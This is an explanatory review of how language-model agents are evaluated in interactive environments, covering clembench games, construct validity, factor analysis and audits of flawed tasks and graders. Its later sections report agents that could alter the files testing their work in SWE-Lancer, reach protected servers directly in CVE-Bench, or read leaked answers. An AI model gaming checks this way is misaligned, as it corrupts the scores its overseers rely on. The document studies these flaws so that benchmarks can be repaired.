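# Evaluating language model agents in interactive environments: what a score measures, which models can take part, and how finely failure can be traced

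## What happens when an agent is tested in an interactive environment

An interactive evaluation is a test in which a language model acts on a system over several turns, and each action changes what the model faces next. The system may be a website, a computer terminal, a game or a customer-service desk with a simulated customer. The model reads a description of the situation, writes an action as text, reads the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal, breaks a rule or runs out of turns. Developers run such tests because language models increasingly work as agents that edit code, browse the web or handle support requests in many small steps, and a test of single answers misses most of that work.

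### One episode of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a word for another to guess, without using the word itself or a few related words. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) shows the start of a game in which the language model Llama-3.1-405B played both roles. The target word was "ugly", and the forbidden words were "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The game ran on clembench, a collection of language games that Schlangen's group at the University of Potsdam has used to test models since 2023.

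A program called the Game Master handles every message between the players. It first sent the describer the rules, the target word, the forbidden words, and an instruction to begin every reply with "CLUE:". This message was the describer's first observation, which is what a model sees before it acts. The describer's action was its reply, "CLUE: Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression."

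The Game Master parses such text before passing it on. It looks for the keyword, extracts the clue and checks it for forbidden words. The parser is strict, so even slight variations in format fail. Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), who introduced the games in *clembench*, preferred this to a parser that has to interpret content. This clue passed, so the Game Master sent it to the guesser with a separate set of instructions, and the guesser replied "GUESS: Eyesore".

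The wrong guess changed the state of the game, which is the Game Master's record of where things stand. The record now showed that one guess had been used and the target had not been found. The describer then received a new observation, which reported the guess and asked for another clue. The loop then started again, but the describer now knew that its first clue had led the partner to a word for an ugly thing, so its second clue should point towards the quality instead.

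The rules allow three guesses. If the guesser finds the word on turn *t*, the pair earns 100/*t* points, so guessing "ugly" on the second turn scores 50 and on the third about 33. Three wrong guesses end the game with a score of 0. A reply in the wrong format aborts the episode, which then gets no quality score. Chalamalasetti and colleagues show an episode with the target word "Israel" that was aborted because the describer left out "CLUE:". In another transcript from 2025, Llama-3.3-70B described "winter" as "Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures" and guessed it on the first try, which scores 100.

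Larger evaluations have the same parts, usually as separate programs. The *harness*, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that lets a model act over several turns. It consists of the prompts, tools, parser, memory and control logic. The model and harness together form the *agent*. The *environment* receives the agent's actions, changes state and returns observations. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, and its *trajectory* is the full record of observations, actions and tool results. A *grader* turns the trajectory, or the state at the end, into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls an episode a trial, uses a flight-booking agent to show why the trajectory and the final state need separate names. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

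In clembench, the Game Master parses responses like a harness, keeps the state like an environment, and also grades. In its Taboo game, the guesser is also part of the describer's environment, so the score depends on both models. Chalamalasetti and colleagues measured an average of 93.6 points over completed games when GPT-4 described and GPT-3.5 guessed, and 62.6 when the roles were swapped.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a tuple (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, *U*, *O*). *S* is the set of states, *A* the set of actions, *U* the set of task instructions and *O* the set of observations. The transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* gives the next state for each state and action, and *R* assigns the reward. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees an observation but never the whole state, as the guesser in Taboo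 never sees the target word. In *AgentBench*, an episode can end normally, exceed the model's context length, fail on an invalid format, fail on a well-formed but impossible action, or reach the turn limit.

### Fixed tests, preference votes and games

Schlangen and colleagues contrast game play with two older ways of evaluating language models. One is reference-based evaluation, in which researchers write the questions and correct answers in advance, the model answers each question once, and a script compares its answers with the correct ones. Researchers can closely control what the test contains and easily repeat it, but the test becomes less reliable as it ages. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) notes that as training corpora grow, fixed questions become more likely to leak into them, and developers can overfit to a particular test.

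Preference-based evaluation does not use reference answers. On the website LM Arena, visitors type in whatever they want help with, the site sends the request to several models, and the visitor picks the response they like best. The requests are real and the conversation can continue, but evaluators can't control what people ask or run the same test twice. The evaluation also has no fixed endpoint, since the ranking grows more stable as more votes come in.

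Dialogue games take some properties from each. The designer fixes the games, prompts and target words in advance, which keeps control high. Models play without human partners, so anyone can repeat the run. Success means reaching a goal state under the rules, so grading requires no reference answer. For example, nobody has to write a reference clue for "ugly", because any legal clue that leads to the right guess counts as a success. This makes new material quick to produce. According to Schlangen and colleagues, a simple new game can take as little as two or three hours to build.

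The three methods can rank the same models differently. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ran the clembench games in 30 languages and compared the English ranking of five recent models with their ranking on other tests. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no association. τ was 0.60 against LM Arena, 0.40 against the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 0.00 against BrowseComp, a test of agents that search the web. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, ranked third in the games and 91st on LM Arena. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that five models are far too few to establish a correlation, but they read the pattern as a sign that games measure something that other tests do not. The zero against BrowseComp also suggests that two interactive tests can have little in common.

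### What interaction adds

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, a position paper by Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), treats any evaluation as a mapping *E*: *X* → *Y* from evidence to judgments. In a conventional test, *X* contains final answers. In an interactive test, *X* contains trajectories in which what the system encountered depended partly on its own earlier behaviour, and this dependence must matter for the judgment. A task with a single tool call can meet these conditions, but a scripted dialogue whose later prompts are fixed from the start does not, however many turns it has. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of model training, makes nearly the same distinction, based on whether the model's actions influence later states, observations or rewards.

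Wordle, another of the clembench games, reveals failures that a single-answer test would miss. The player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters fit. In 2023 nearly all models could produce valid five-letter words, so each guess looked fine on its own. But even GPT-4 solved very few puzzles, and most models kept repeating letters without using the feedback. Hakimov and colleagues, writing about later models, still describe Wordle as a game on which every model scores poorly.

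*MT-PingEval* (2026) isolates the effect of turns more directly. Its games give each player private information, hold the total amount of text constant and vary only the number of turns. The models generally did no better with more turns and often did worse, even though more turns should help by letting the players react to each other. This was partly because the models used words on needless apologies and uncritical agreement.

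Interactive tests also show whether an agent can recover from its mistakes. If a task has 20 necessary steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.95, independently, and can never repair a mistake, it will finish 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of such tasks. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it will finish about 60%, even though its first attempts are no more accurate. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why accuracy on single steps is a poor predictor of success on long tasks.

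Xuan and colleagues want graders to use more of this evidence. They mapped existing interactive benchmarks and found that most record whole trajectories but score only whether the final state was right, and that few measure recovery. They argue that a success-only score has its own assumption, that all successful trajectories are equally good. It gives a coding agent that passes the tests with a brittle patch the same score as one that found the fault. This is their reply to the common defence that final success is objective and any score for the process is a matter of taste. In response to the worry that agents will learn to write trajectories that merely look careful, they point out that a test can cause a real failure and check whether the agent repairs it. Both replies seem right in principle, though testing repairs this way takes much more engineering than checking the final state.

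They would keep a test fixed when the input and the final answer contain everything needed for the judgment, because a fixed test is cheaper, cleaner and easier to reproduce.

### What it costs

Text games are among the cheaper interactive environments to run. At list prices, a run of 400 episodes in English cost Hakimov and colleagues $24.70 with GPT-5.4, $30.60 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.52 with the small open-weight model Gemma-4-26B. These figures can mislead, because a model that aborts early uses less text and so costs less.

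Software tasks cost far more. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that one run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, costs several hundred dollars, and that one run through its multimodal version costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight benchmarks. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, testing nine methods on 222 tasks cost about $9,700 and took 1,044 hours of agent time. These figures cover one attempt per task, and a developer who wants to compare versions has to pay again for each one.

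An agent tested in an interactive environment spends some of the time waiting for the environment to respond. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) analysed logs from two well-known benchmarks and found that the environment took up about 34% of the running time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-bench. On a fixed mathematics exam, the share is almost zero.

The effect of the test setup on a score is harder to estimate. Tool access, the number of retries, the way the environment resets and its software version can all change the result, and Xuan and colleagues warn that two groups may report results on the "same" benchmark after running different tests. One mismatched word can make every episode fail, as when a translated Taboo prompt tells the model to begin with one keyword and the parser looks for another. Hakimov and colleagues checked for such mismatches and still found a few combinations of game and language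 with almost no completed episodes, which they attribute to parsing rather than to the models' competence.

### From text adventures to support desks

Researchers tested language agents in text games well before chatbots. TextWorld, from 2019, generated text adventures, and its users expected to train a specialist model to play them. Many such games accepted only commands from a fixed list. General models could later pick up a task from a written prompt without special training, and in 2023 two groups built broad tests that relied on this ability. Chalamalasetti and colleagues released clembench, which had five kinds of game. Liu and colleagues tested 29 models in AgentBench's eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a database, a card game and a web shop.

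More realistic environments soon followed. WebArena has agents work on simulated websites and checks the results, for instance whether an order exists in the shop's records. OSWorld extends this to a whole desktop computer. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report from a real Python project and runs the project's tests on the fix. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on it within a year. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, a second language model plays a customer who wants a refund or a different flight. AI companies have adopted such tests faster than universities. Xuan and colleagues compared 43 benchmark families in recent reports from four leading developers with 360 academic benchmark papers and found that the academic work focused more on single answers.

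### Three problems with a score

All these environments share three difficulties, which Taboo is simple enough to illustrate. The first is that it is hard to tell what the score measures. A score of 50 depends on how well the agent knows words, avoids the forbidden ones and uses its partner's wrong guesses, and also on how good the partner is. Interpreting the score also assumes that the task requires the intended skill (task validity) and that the grader recognises success (outcome validity).

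Another difficulty is that some models cannot complete an episode. In 2023, every Taboo episode was aborted for four of the models that Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested: Koala, Falcon, OpenAssistant and Luminous. Their overall clembench scores, which multiply the share of completed episodes by the quality of play, were close to zero. None of the four got far enough in Taboo to show whether it could describe a word.

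The last question is how precisely a failure can be traced from a score. In Taboo, three wrong guesses earn a 0 whether the clues were vague, the guesser was slow to work out the word, or the describer ignored the guesses. Swapping GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between the two roles suggested that the describer had more influence on the result, but that required a second experiment. Tracing failure is probably harder for a coding agent, which may take a hundred steps before its tests fail, than in Taboo, which has only two roles and three turns.

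## Deciding what the score should measure when one task needs many capabilities

A score of 50 in Taboo could come from a good describer with a poor partner or from a poor describer with a good one. To choose between these explanations, an evaluator first has to decide what the score should measure. Psychologists call this a *construct*, which is a quantity, like openness to experience or mathematical reasoning, that nobody can measure directly as they would height. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures its intended construct.

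*Content validity*, one of several kinds of evidence about what a score measures, concerns coverage. Suppose a developer presents a benchmark as a measure of how well support agents use tools. If every task needs one correct database call, and no task makes the agent choose between tools or refuse a request, the benchmark covers only the part of tool use that is easy to grade. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while evading human oversight and self-replication had none.

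*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same construct agree with each other, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less with tests of other things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses mathematics as an example. A model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another. But if models' mathematics scores correlate with their history trivia scores as strongly as with each other, there is no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

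*Predictive validity* means the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as how many real customers the agent will help. It matters most to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, and evidence for it is probably the hardest to get, because someone has to collect outcomes from real use.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found widespread gaps in construct validity. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the review found that 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity and 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

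The same gaps appear in benchmarks for coding agents, which are among the most heavily tested agents. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks from the release reports of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and excluded one because its documentation was too thin. They found an explicit statement of the construct for only two of the remaining eight, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, and inferred the others from the tasks. Seven of the eight use a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the acceptance criteria. A pass rate on bug reports may be good evidence that an agent can write patches, but it is weak evidence that the agent can design a system, review code or work out what a customer wants. Two benchmarks, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, also grade solutions against written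 criteria such as maintainability. Berndt and colleagues did not audit how the developers had validated their tests, and they do not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid.

### What one task demands

An airline's support agent needs at least six capabilities to handle even a small request, such as moving a customer's flight to Friday.

| Capability | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Reading the instructions | Find the rule in a long policy that cheap tickets carry a change fee |
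| Emitting the format | Write a tool call that the parser accepts |
| Tracking state | Keep straight which booking the customer means and what has already changed |
| Planning | Check for seats on the new flight before cancelling the old one |
| Domain knowledge | Know that a ten-minute connection is too short |
| Recovering from errors | Notice that a payment failed and ask for another card |

A failure in any of the first five can ruin the episode, and the final score looks the same whichever one failed. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts a psychological test of spatial working memory in which the player opens boxes one at a time to find tokens. Once the player finds a token, it moves to a box that has not held it before, so the player has to work out which boxes are still worth opening. In the hardest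 version, the model sees 12 boxes as an image, with no text description, and has 144 guesses.

On a scale from 0 to 1, o4-Mini scored 0.005 and GLM-4.6V scored 0.028. About 98 of o4-Mini's guesses pointed to boxes that do not exist, and about 119 of GLM-4.6V's guesses contained no answer that the parser could read. These figures are averages over three runs. Neither score is much evidence of whether the model can keep track of tokens, which is the purpose of the test.

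The setup can also change what the score measures, even when the game stays the same. People taking the original test must remember which boxes they have opened. The models received the full history of moves at every turn, so their version tests whether they can use that information, not whether they can remember it. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave 11 human players the same history, the players' average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981.

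### When capabilities multiply

A simple model shows how much a single pass rate can hide. Suppose a task needs the first five capabilities in the table. In each episode, capability *i* is good enough with probability *cᵢ*, independently of the others, and the agent succeeds only if all five are good enough. Its pass rate is then

*P* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄ × *c*₅

| Capability levels | Pass rate | Expected successes in 50 episodes |
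|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | 0.59 | 30 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.6 | 0.39 | 20 |
| Four at 0.6, one at 0.9 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Five at 0.6 | 0.08 | 4 |

If a task needs five capabilities to all succeed, and failures in each are independent, an agent with a 0.9 chance of success on each still fails the task about four times in ten. An agent with a 0.6 chance on each fails more than nine times in ten, although no single capability stands out as weak.

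Suppose the developer of the weaker agent improves its planning from 0.6 to 0.9. Its pass rate rises from 0.08 to 0.12, or about two more successes in 50 episodes. Two 50-episode runs of the unchanged agent would often differ by that much. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need roughly 900 episodes with each version. The same improvement in an agent whose other four capabilities are at 0.9 raises the pass rate from 0.39 to 0.59, or about ten more successes in 50. The gain from improving one capability is proportional to the product of the others, so real progress in a weak model can barely change its overall score.

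An evaluator also cannot tell from the pass rate which capability is low. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *P* = log *c*₁ + … + log *c*₅, which is one equation with five unknowns. A pass rate of 0.59 could come from five capabilities at 0.9, or from four perfect ones and a fifth at 0.59. Running more episodes makes the estimate of *P* more precise but doesn't add an equation. Other kinds of task, such as those that need no domain knowledge or no planning, can add equations. In principle, five kinds of task with sufficiently different demands would identify all five levels. But the evaluator would have to know exactly which capabilities each kind needs, and each capability would have to stay at the same level across all five.

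Real capabilities are not independent either, because some tasks are harder in every respect. If each of the five capabilities is at 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.3 on the other half, its average is still 0.6, but the pass rate is 0.30 rather than the 0.08 expected if they were independent. Recovery from errors cannot be treated as a factor in the product, because it matters only after something else has gone wrong, and a careless planner that notices its mistakes may still finish. One capability can also interfere with another. Haznitrama and colleagues switched off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on a set of pattern puzzles, because the models reasoned for so long that they hit the output limit and scored worse.

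Multiplying can also give too high a figure when the factors are dependent. Caban applies the same arithmetic to the measurement process. If task generation loses 30% of the valid signal, the simulated user 20% and the grading 25%, at most 42% remains. Caban offers this as a heuristic, and warns that the true figure is lower when the stages share biases, as they may if one provider supplies them all.

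The product model therefore helps with interpreting scores but is a poor tool for calculating capabilities from them. How much this matters depends on the evaluator's claim. An airline that wants to know whether an agent can handle flight changes does not need to separate the capabilities, because real customers make all the demands at once. It needs representative tasks and, ideally, a check against real outcomes. A researcher who wants to make a claim about planning must either make the other demands so easy that nearly every agent meets them, which in the model means pushing four of the five levels towards 1, or measure them separately.

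On the hard version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only the image and 0.989 when it also received a text description that added no new information about the state of the game. The lower score was probably due mostly to trouble working from the image.

### Comparing games with tests of single abilities

Comparing a mixed score with tests that each target one ability can also show what the score reflects. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) did this for eight open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on two large question benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and on seven games from clembench, including Taboo and three versions of Wordle. They also used existing tests of abilities such as working memory, logical reasoning and emotional intelligence.

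The games separated the models more clearly than the question benchmarks did. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about the same size and did about equally well on the benchmarks, but they differed widely on several games. Momentè and colleagues conclude that size matters for interactive language use but does not guarantee good performance.

They then calculated rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between the cognitive tests and the two kinds of benchmark. Causal and logical reasoning correlated with both. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games. Planning, perhaps surprisingly, correlated more with the question benchmarks.

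This is the right kind of evidence for convergent and discriminant validity, but there is very little of it. Eight models form only 28 pairs, so swapping two neighbours in one ranking would change τ by about 0.07. The detailed results contain 84 correlations, about four of which would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance if there were no real relationships. A test of social common sense correlated slightly negatively with every game in the analysis, which fits badly with the idea that games draw on social skills. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their work speculative because suitable tests of single abilities hardly exist for language models. They also left standard Wordle and one other game out of the correlations because the models' scores were too low.

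The choice of models matters even more when evaluating weak ones. Momentè and colleagues first excluded every model that scored 70% or less on IFEval, a test of following instructions, so their results cannot show what a game score means for a model that struggles with instructions. Among the eight remaining models, IFEval scores still correlated with scores on all five games analysed (τ between 0.62 and 0.76). This is partly because aborted games lower a clembench score, so the score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Better models may also be better at everything.

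### The case for a single general capability

That last possibility underlies a serious objection to listing capabilities at all, which comes from *factor analysis*, a method psychologists developed to study human intelligence. Its basic equation is *x* = *Lf* + *e*. Here *x* is the list of one model's benchmark scores, *f* is the model's levels on a few hidden factors, *L* contains the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and *e* is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations between benchmark scores across many models.

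Haznitrama and colleagues applied the method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, with all loadings above 0.76. The two interactive benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (0.83) and τ-Bench (0.82), depended on this general factor about as much as the fixed question sets did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and gives each model one capability number that predicts its benchmark scores well. These results suggest that a developer could run a cheap test and infer most of the other scores, which is largely true for ranking models that are far apart in overall strength.

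Even if factor analysis finds a single factor, one number may not show what limits a particular model. Suppose that across 100 models, reading, formatting, planning and knowledge all rise together, and state tracking is always 0.3 below the rest. The models' scores would also rise together, so factor analysis would find one factor, even though state tracking was every model's weakest capability. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it cannot detect a weakness they all share.

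The general factor also leaves much unexplained. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. This is 89% for the science questions of GPQA Diamond but 67% for τ-Bench. The remaining third of τ-Bench's variance comes from noise and whatever is specific to helping a simulated customer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

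The general factor's meaning is less clear than its share of the variance. Kearns fitted factor models to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In the ordinary analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance and correlated fairly closely with the number of parameters (*R*² = 0.47). Kearns concluded that this factor mostly reflected model size, and built an alternative, the "structured capabilities model", in which model size influences several separate capabilities, and these determine the scores along an S-shaped curve. In this analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

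Kearns credits this to the explicit treatment of size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to be mostly responsible. The number of capabilities researchers find depends heavily on such choices. Zhu lists earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. The new model also predicted scores on unseen subtasks with a lower average error than an established method, but the improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). Kearns makes no causal claim, and all the tasks were fixed questions.

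Zhu extended this work to include agent benchmarks, using a leaderboard from July 2026. The main analysis covered 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid or agentic work, including Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench. The largest factor explained 74.5% of the common variance and was correlated with the models' release dates (*R*² = 0.51). When Zhu adjusted for release date, the share fell to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no decrease.

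The four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, so they failed the test of discriminant validity. But when Zhu left out each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, three factors explained 81% of the variance in the missing scores, compared with 77% for a plain average. This small gain held for the linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. It also applied to the eight other benchmarks, so it is evidence that one number leaves out something about models in general, not that agentic work is a distinct capability.

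Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions. They compared six possible factor structures. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each structure left some questions more closely related than it could explain. The researchers warn that two equal totals may therefore mix general capability, benchmark-specific skill and test artefacts in different and unknown proportions.

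Zhu proposes that developers of new benchmarks run both kinds of test. The developer first removes the trend over time and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor, then checks whether several factors predict its scores better than an average does. A benchmark that passes neither test is probably measuring general progress again. Both tests require scores from many models, so they are of little use to a team that wants to know what limits its one agent.

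## Checking the task and the grader

A team with only one agent can still check the benchmark itself. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target capability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Together they form a chain:

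target capability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive grade

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (ABC), a list of yes-or-no items that also covers how developers report their results. An agent can complete a task without the skill being tested, or fail it despite having the skill, and a grader can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

| What goes wrong | Usual name | Example | Effect on the score |
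|---|---|---|---|
| An agent succeeds without the capability | Shortcut | Agents in SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, could alter the files that tested their work | Too high |
| A capable agent cannot succeed | Impossible task | WebArena's copy of a web forum could block agents that sent requests too quickly | Too low |
| The grader passes a failed attempt | Lenient grading | WebArena accepted an answer that put a journey at 45 + 8 minutes, when the right answer was 63 | Too high |
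| The grader fails a successful attempt | Strict grading | OSWorld's grader looked for page elements that live websites had since removed | Too low |

Lenient and strict errors don't simply cancel out. If a grader passes a share *a* of failed attempts and fails a share *b* of successful ones, an agent with a true success rate *p* will score on average

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a grader passes 5% of failures and fails 5% of successes, an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time scores 14%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 86%. Lenient grading distorts the scores of weak agents most, because they have more failures for the grader to pass by mistake.

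### The agent that does nothing

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. At the end of each conversation, the grader compares the database with a reference copy, and for some tasks it also looks for certain words in the agent's replies. Some simulated customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that returns an empty reply.

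Zhu and colleagues found that the empty agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. The empty agent behaves the same way every time, so it would still score 38% on the airline tasks under a stricter rule that counts a task only if the agent passes it on every one of several attempts. A real agent's score usually falls under that rule.

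This does not mean that GPT-4o was worse at customer service than an agent that does nothing. The empty agent fails every task that requires a change to the database, while GPT-4o could fail a refusal task by making a forbidden change. Failing a refusal task therefore shows that the agent broke a rule, but passing one is only weak evidence that it understood the policy. An evaluator who can't change the test can at least report the 19 tasks that the empty agent passes separately from the other 31.

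It isn't obvious which of the two conditions τ-bench failed to meet. The paper calls this a failure of task validity, but the project's web page, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the empty agent completed it by a shortcut. If the task is to tell the customer why the change is impossible, the agent failed and the grader wrongly passed it. The first reading is a reason to change the tasks, for example by adding a permitted request to each forbidden one, and the second is a reason to grade the conversation as well.

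The benchmark's developers have partly followed the second course. *τ²-Bench* (2025) introduced separate criteria for the database, the agent's actions and what it tells the customer. However, *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which compares the scoring rules of two releases, reports that the March 2026 version still grades airline tasks only on the database and required outputs, so an empty agent can probably still pass any refusal task that has no required output. In the same version, 112 of the 114 retail tasks have a language model check the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks specify anything for it to check.

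The airline tasks had other problems too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version for a public leaderboard of agents, keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. It drops the rest for faults such as wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, and requests that involve dates already in the past. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected many tasks. Its *τ³-Bench* includes fixes to wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions from outside audits, including one by Amazon.

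### The 2025 audit and later repairs

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only Cybench, a set of security challenges, got full marks for both kinds of validity.

These counts are a poor measure of how wrong the scores were, because each checklist item is worth one point however serious the flaw. MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, lost a point for task validity because its prompt does not give the version of tools such as Python, while τ-bench lost none. The error sizes that Zhu and colleagues measured are more useful.

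The largest error from incomplete testing was in KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader ran each program on random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. It varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so a program that would fail on other shapes could pass. Zhu and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, look for flaws in a sample of programs and write extra tests, then checked the tests by hand. When they ran the tests on a larger published set of programs, they found that the original grader had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. A few tasks could hardly reveal an error. In one, the program must compute the mean of a softmax, a function that turns *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the correct answer is 1/*n* whatever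 the input.

WebArena's scores were 1.4 to 5.2 points too high, partly because the grader ignored irrelevant text around a right answer and partly because a language model misjudged some answers. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. For one type of attack, its grader looked for a command in the database log without checking that it had run, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents could also directly reach a server that they were supposed to reach only through a successful attack. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

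OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated performance. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks for the Chrome browser, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is about 28% of 46, they appear to have assumed that the agent would otherwise have completed all the broken tasks.

All these figures describe the benchmarks as they stood in early 2025. Zhu and colleagues fixed CVE-Bench themselves. OSWorld has a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and WebArena has one too. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the revised WebArena as having audited tasks and reference answers, and graders that always give the same result for the same run.

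A stricter grader can introduce new errors. In the revised WebArena, some tasks count as successful only if the browser sends a particular request to the website. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent, Baya, that uses the sites' programming interfaces instead of clicking through their pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task asks for, but the new grader does not count it because no browser sent the expected request.

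SWE-bench Verified is a repaired version of SWE-bench. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 programming tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, and that the 500 Verified tasks came from the remainder. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. According to Zhu and colleagues, these tests raised scores by only about two points but made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Scores near the top are so close that a small grading error can change the ranking.

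Impossible tasks are also common in newer benchmarks. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced fixes to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside resources that had changed since release, and eight had too few computing resources for every valid solution to finish reliably. In others, the instructions did not match the tests. One required a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for the output of a different database system. The largest gain from the fixes was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and no task remained unsolved.

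Some developers now publish their own results on the checklist. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on scanned financial records, reports that it fails the requirement to freeze the setup because an online tool it relies on changed during the test.

### Exposure, use and misleading credit

A checklist can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether an agent took it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search the records of finished runs for evidence that agents took shortcuts. They define *protocol validity* as the requirement that an agent still need the intended capability to earn the score. The protocol includes everything that affects the score, such as the files an agent can read, the feedback it gets and the grading procedure.

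Shao and colleagues separate three findings. *Exposure* means that the setup lets the agent reach an answer or hidden data, or control the grading. *Use* means that the agent takes advantage of this. *Misleading credit* means that the resulting score overstates the agent's capability.

None of these findings establishes the others. In AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, one task stored its expected results where the agent could read them, but the agent ignored them and wrote a genuine program. An agent may also open a hidden file but not use it in its answer, so its score is unaffected. In WildClawBench, a test of long everyday tasks, one agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the requested summary, but the grader gave it full marks. The agent had not exploited anything, so only a better grader, not tighter restrictions on agents, could have prevented the error.

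Where possible, Shao and colleagues also measure the gap

*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

*S*<sub>exploit</sub> is the score with the shortcut, and *S*<sub>intended</sub> is the score on the same task without it. Both range from 0 to 1. An agent that scores 0.9 with access to a leaked answer and 0.3 without it has a gap of 0.6.

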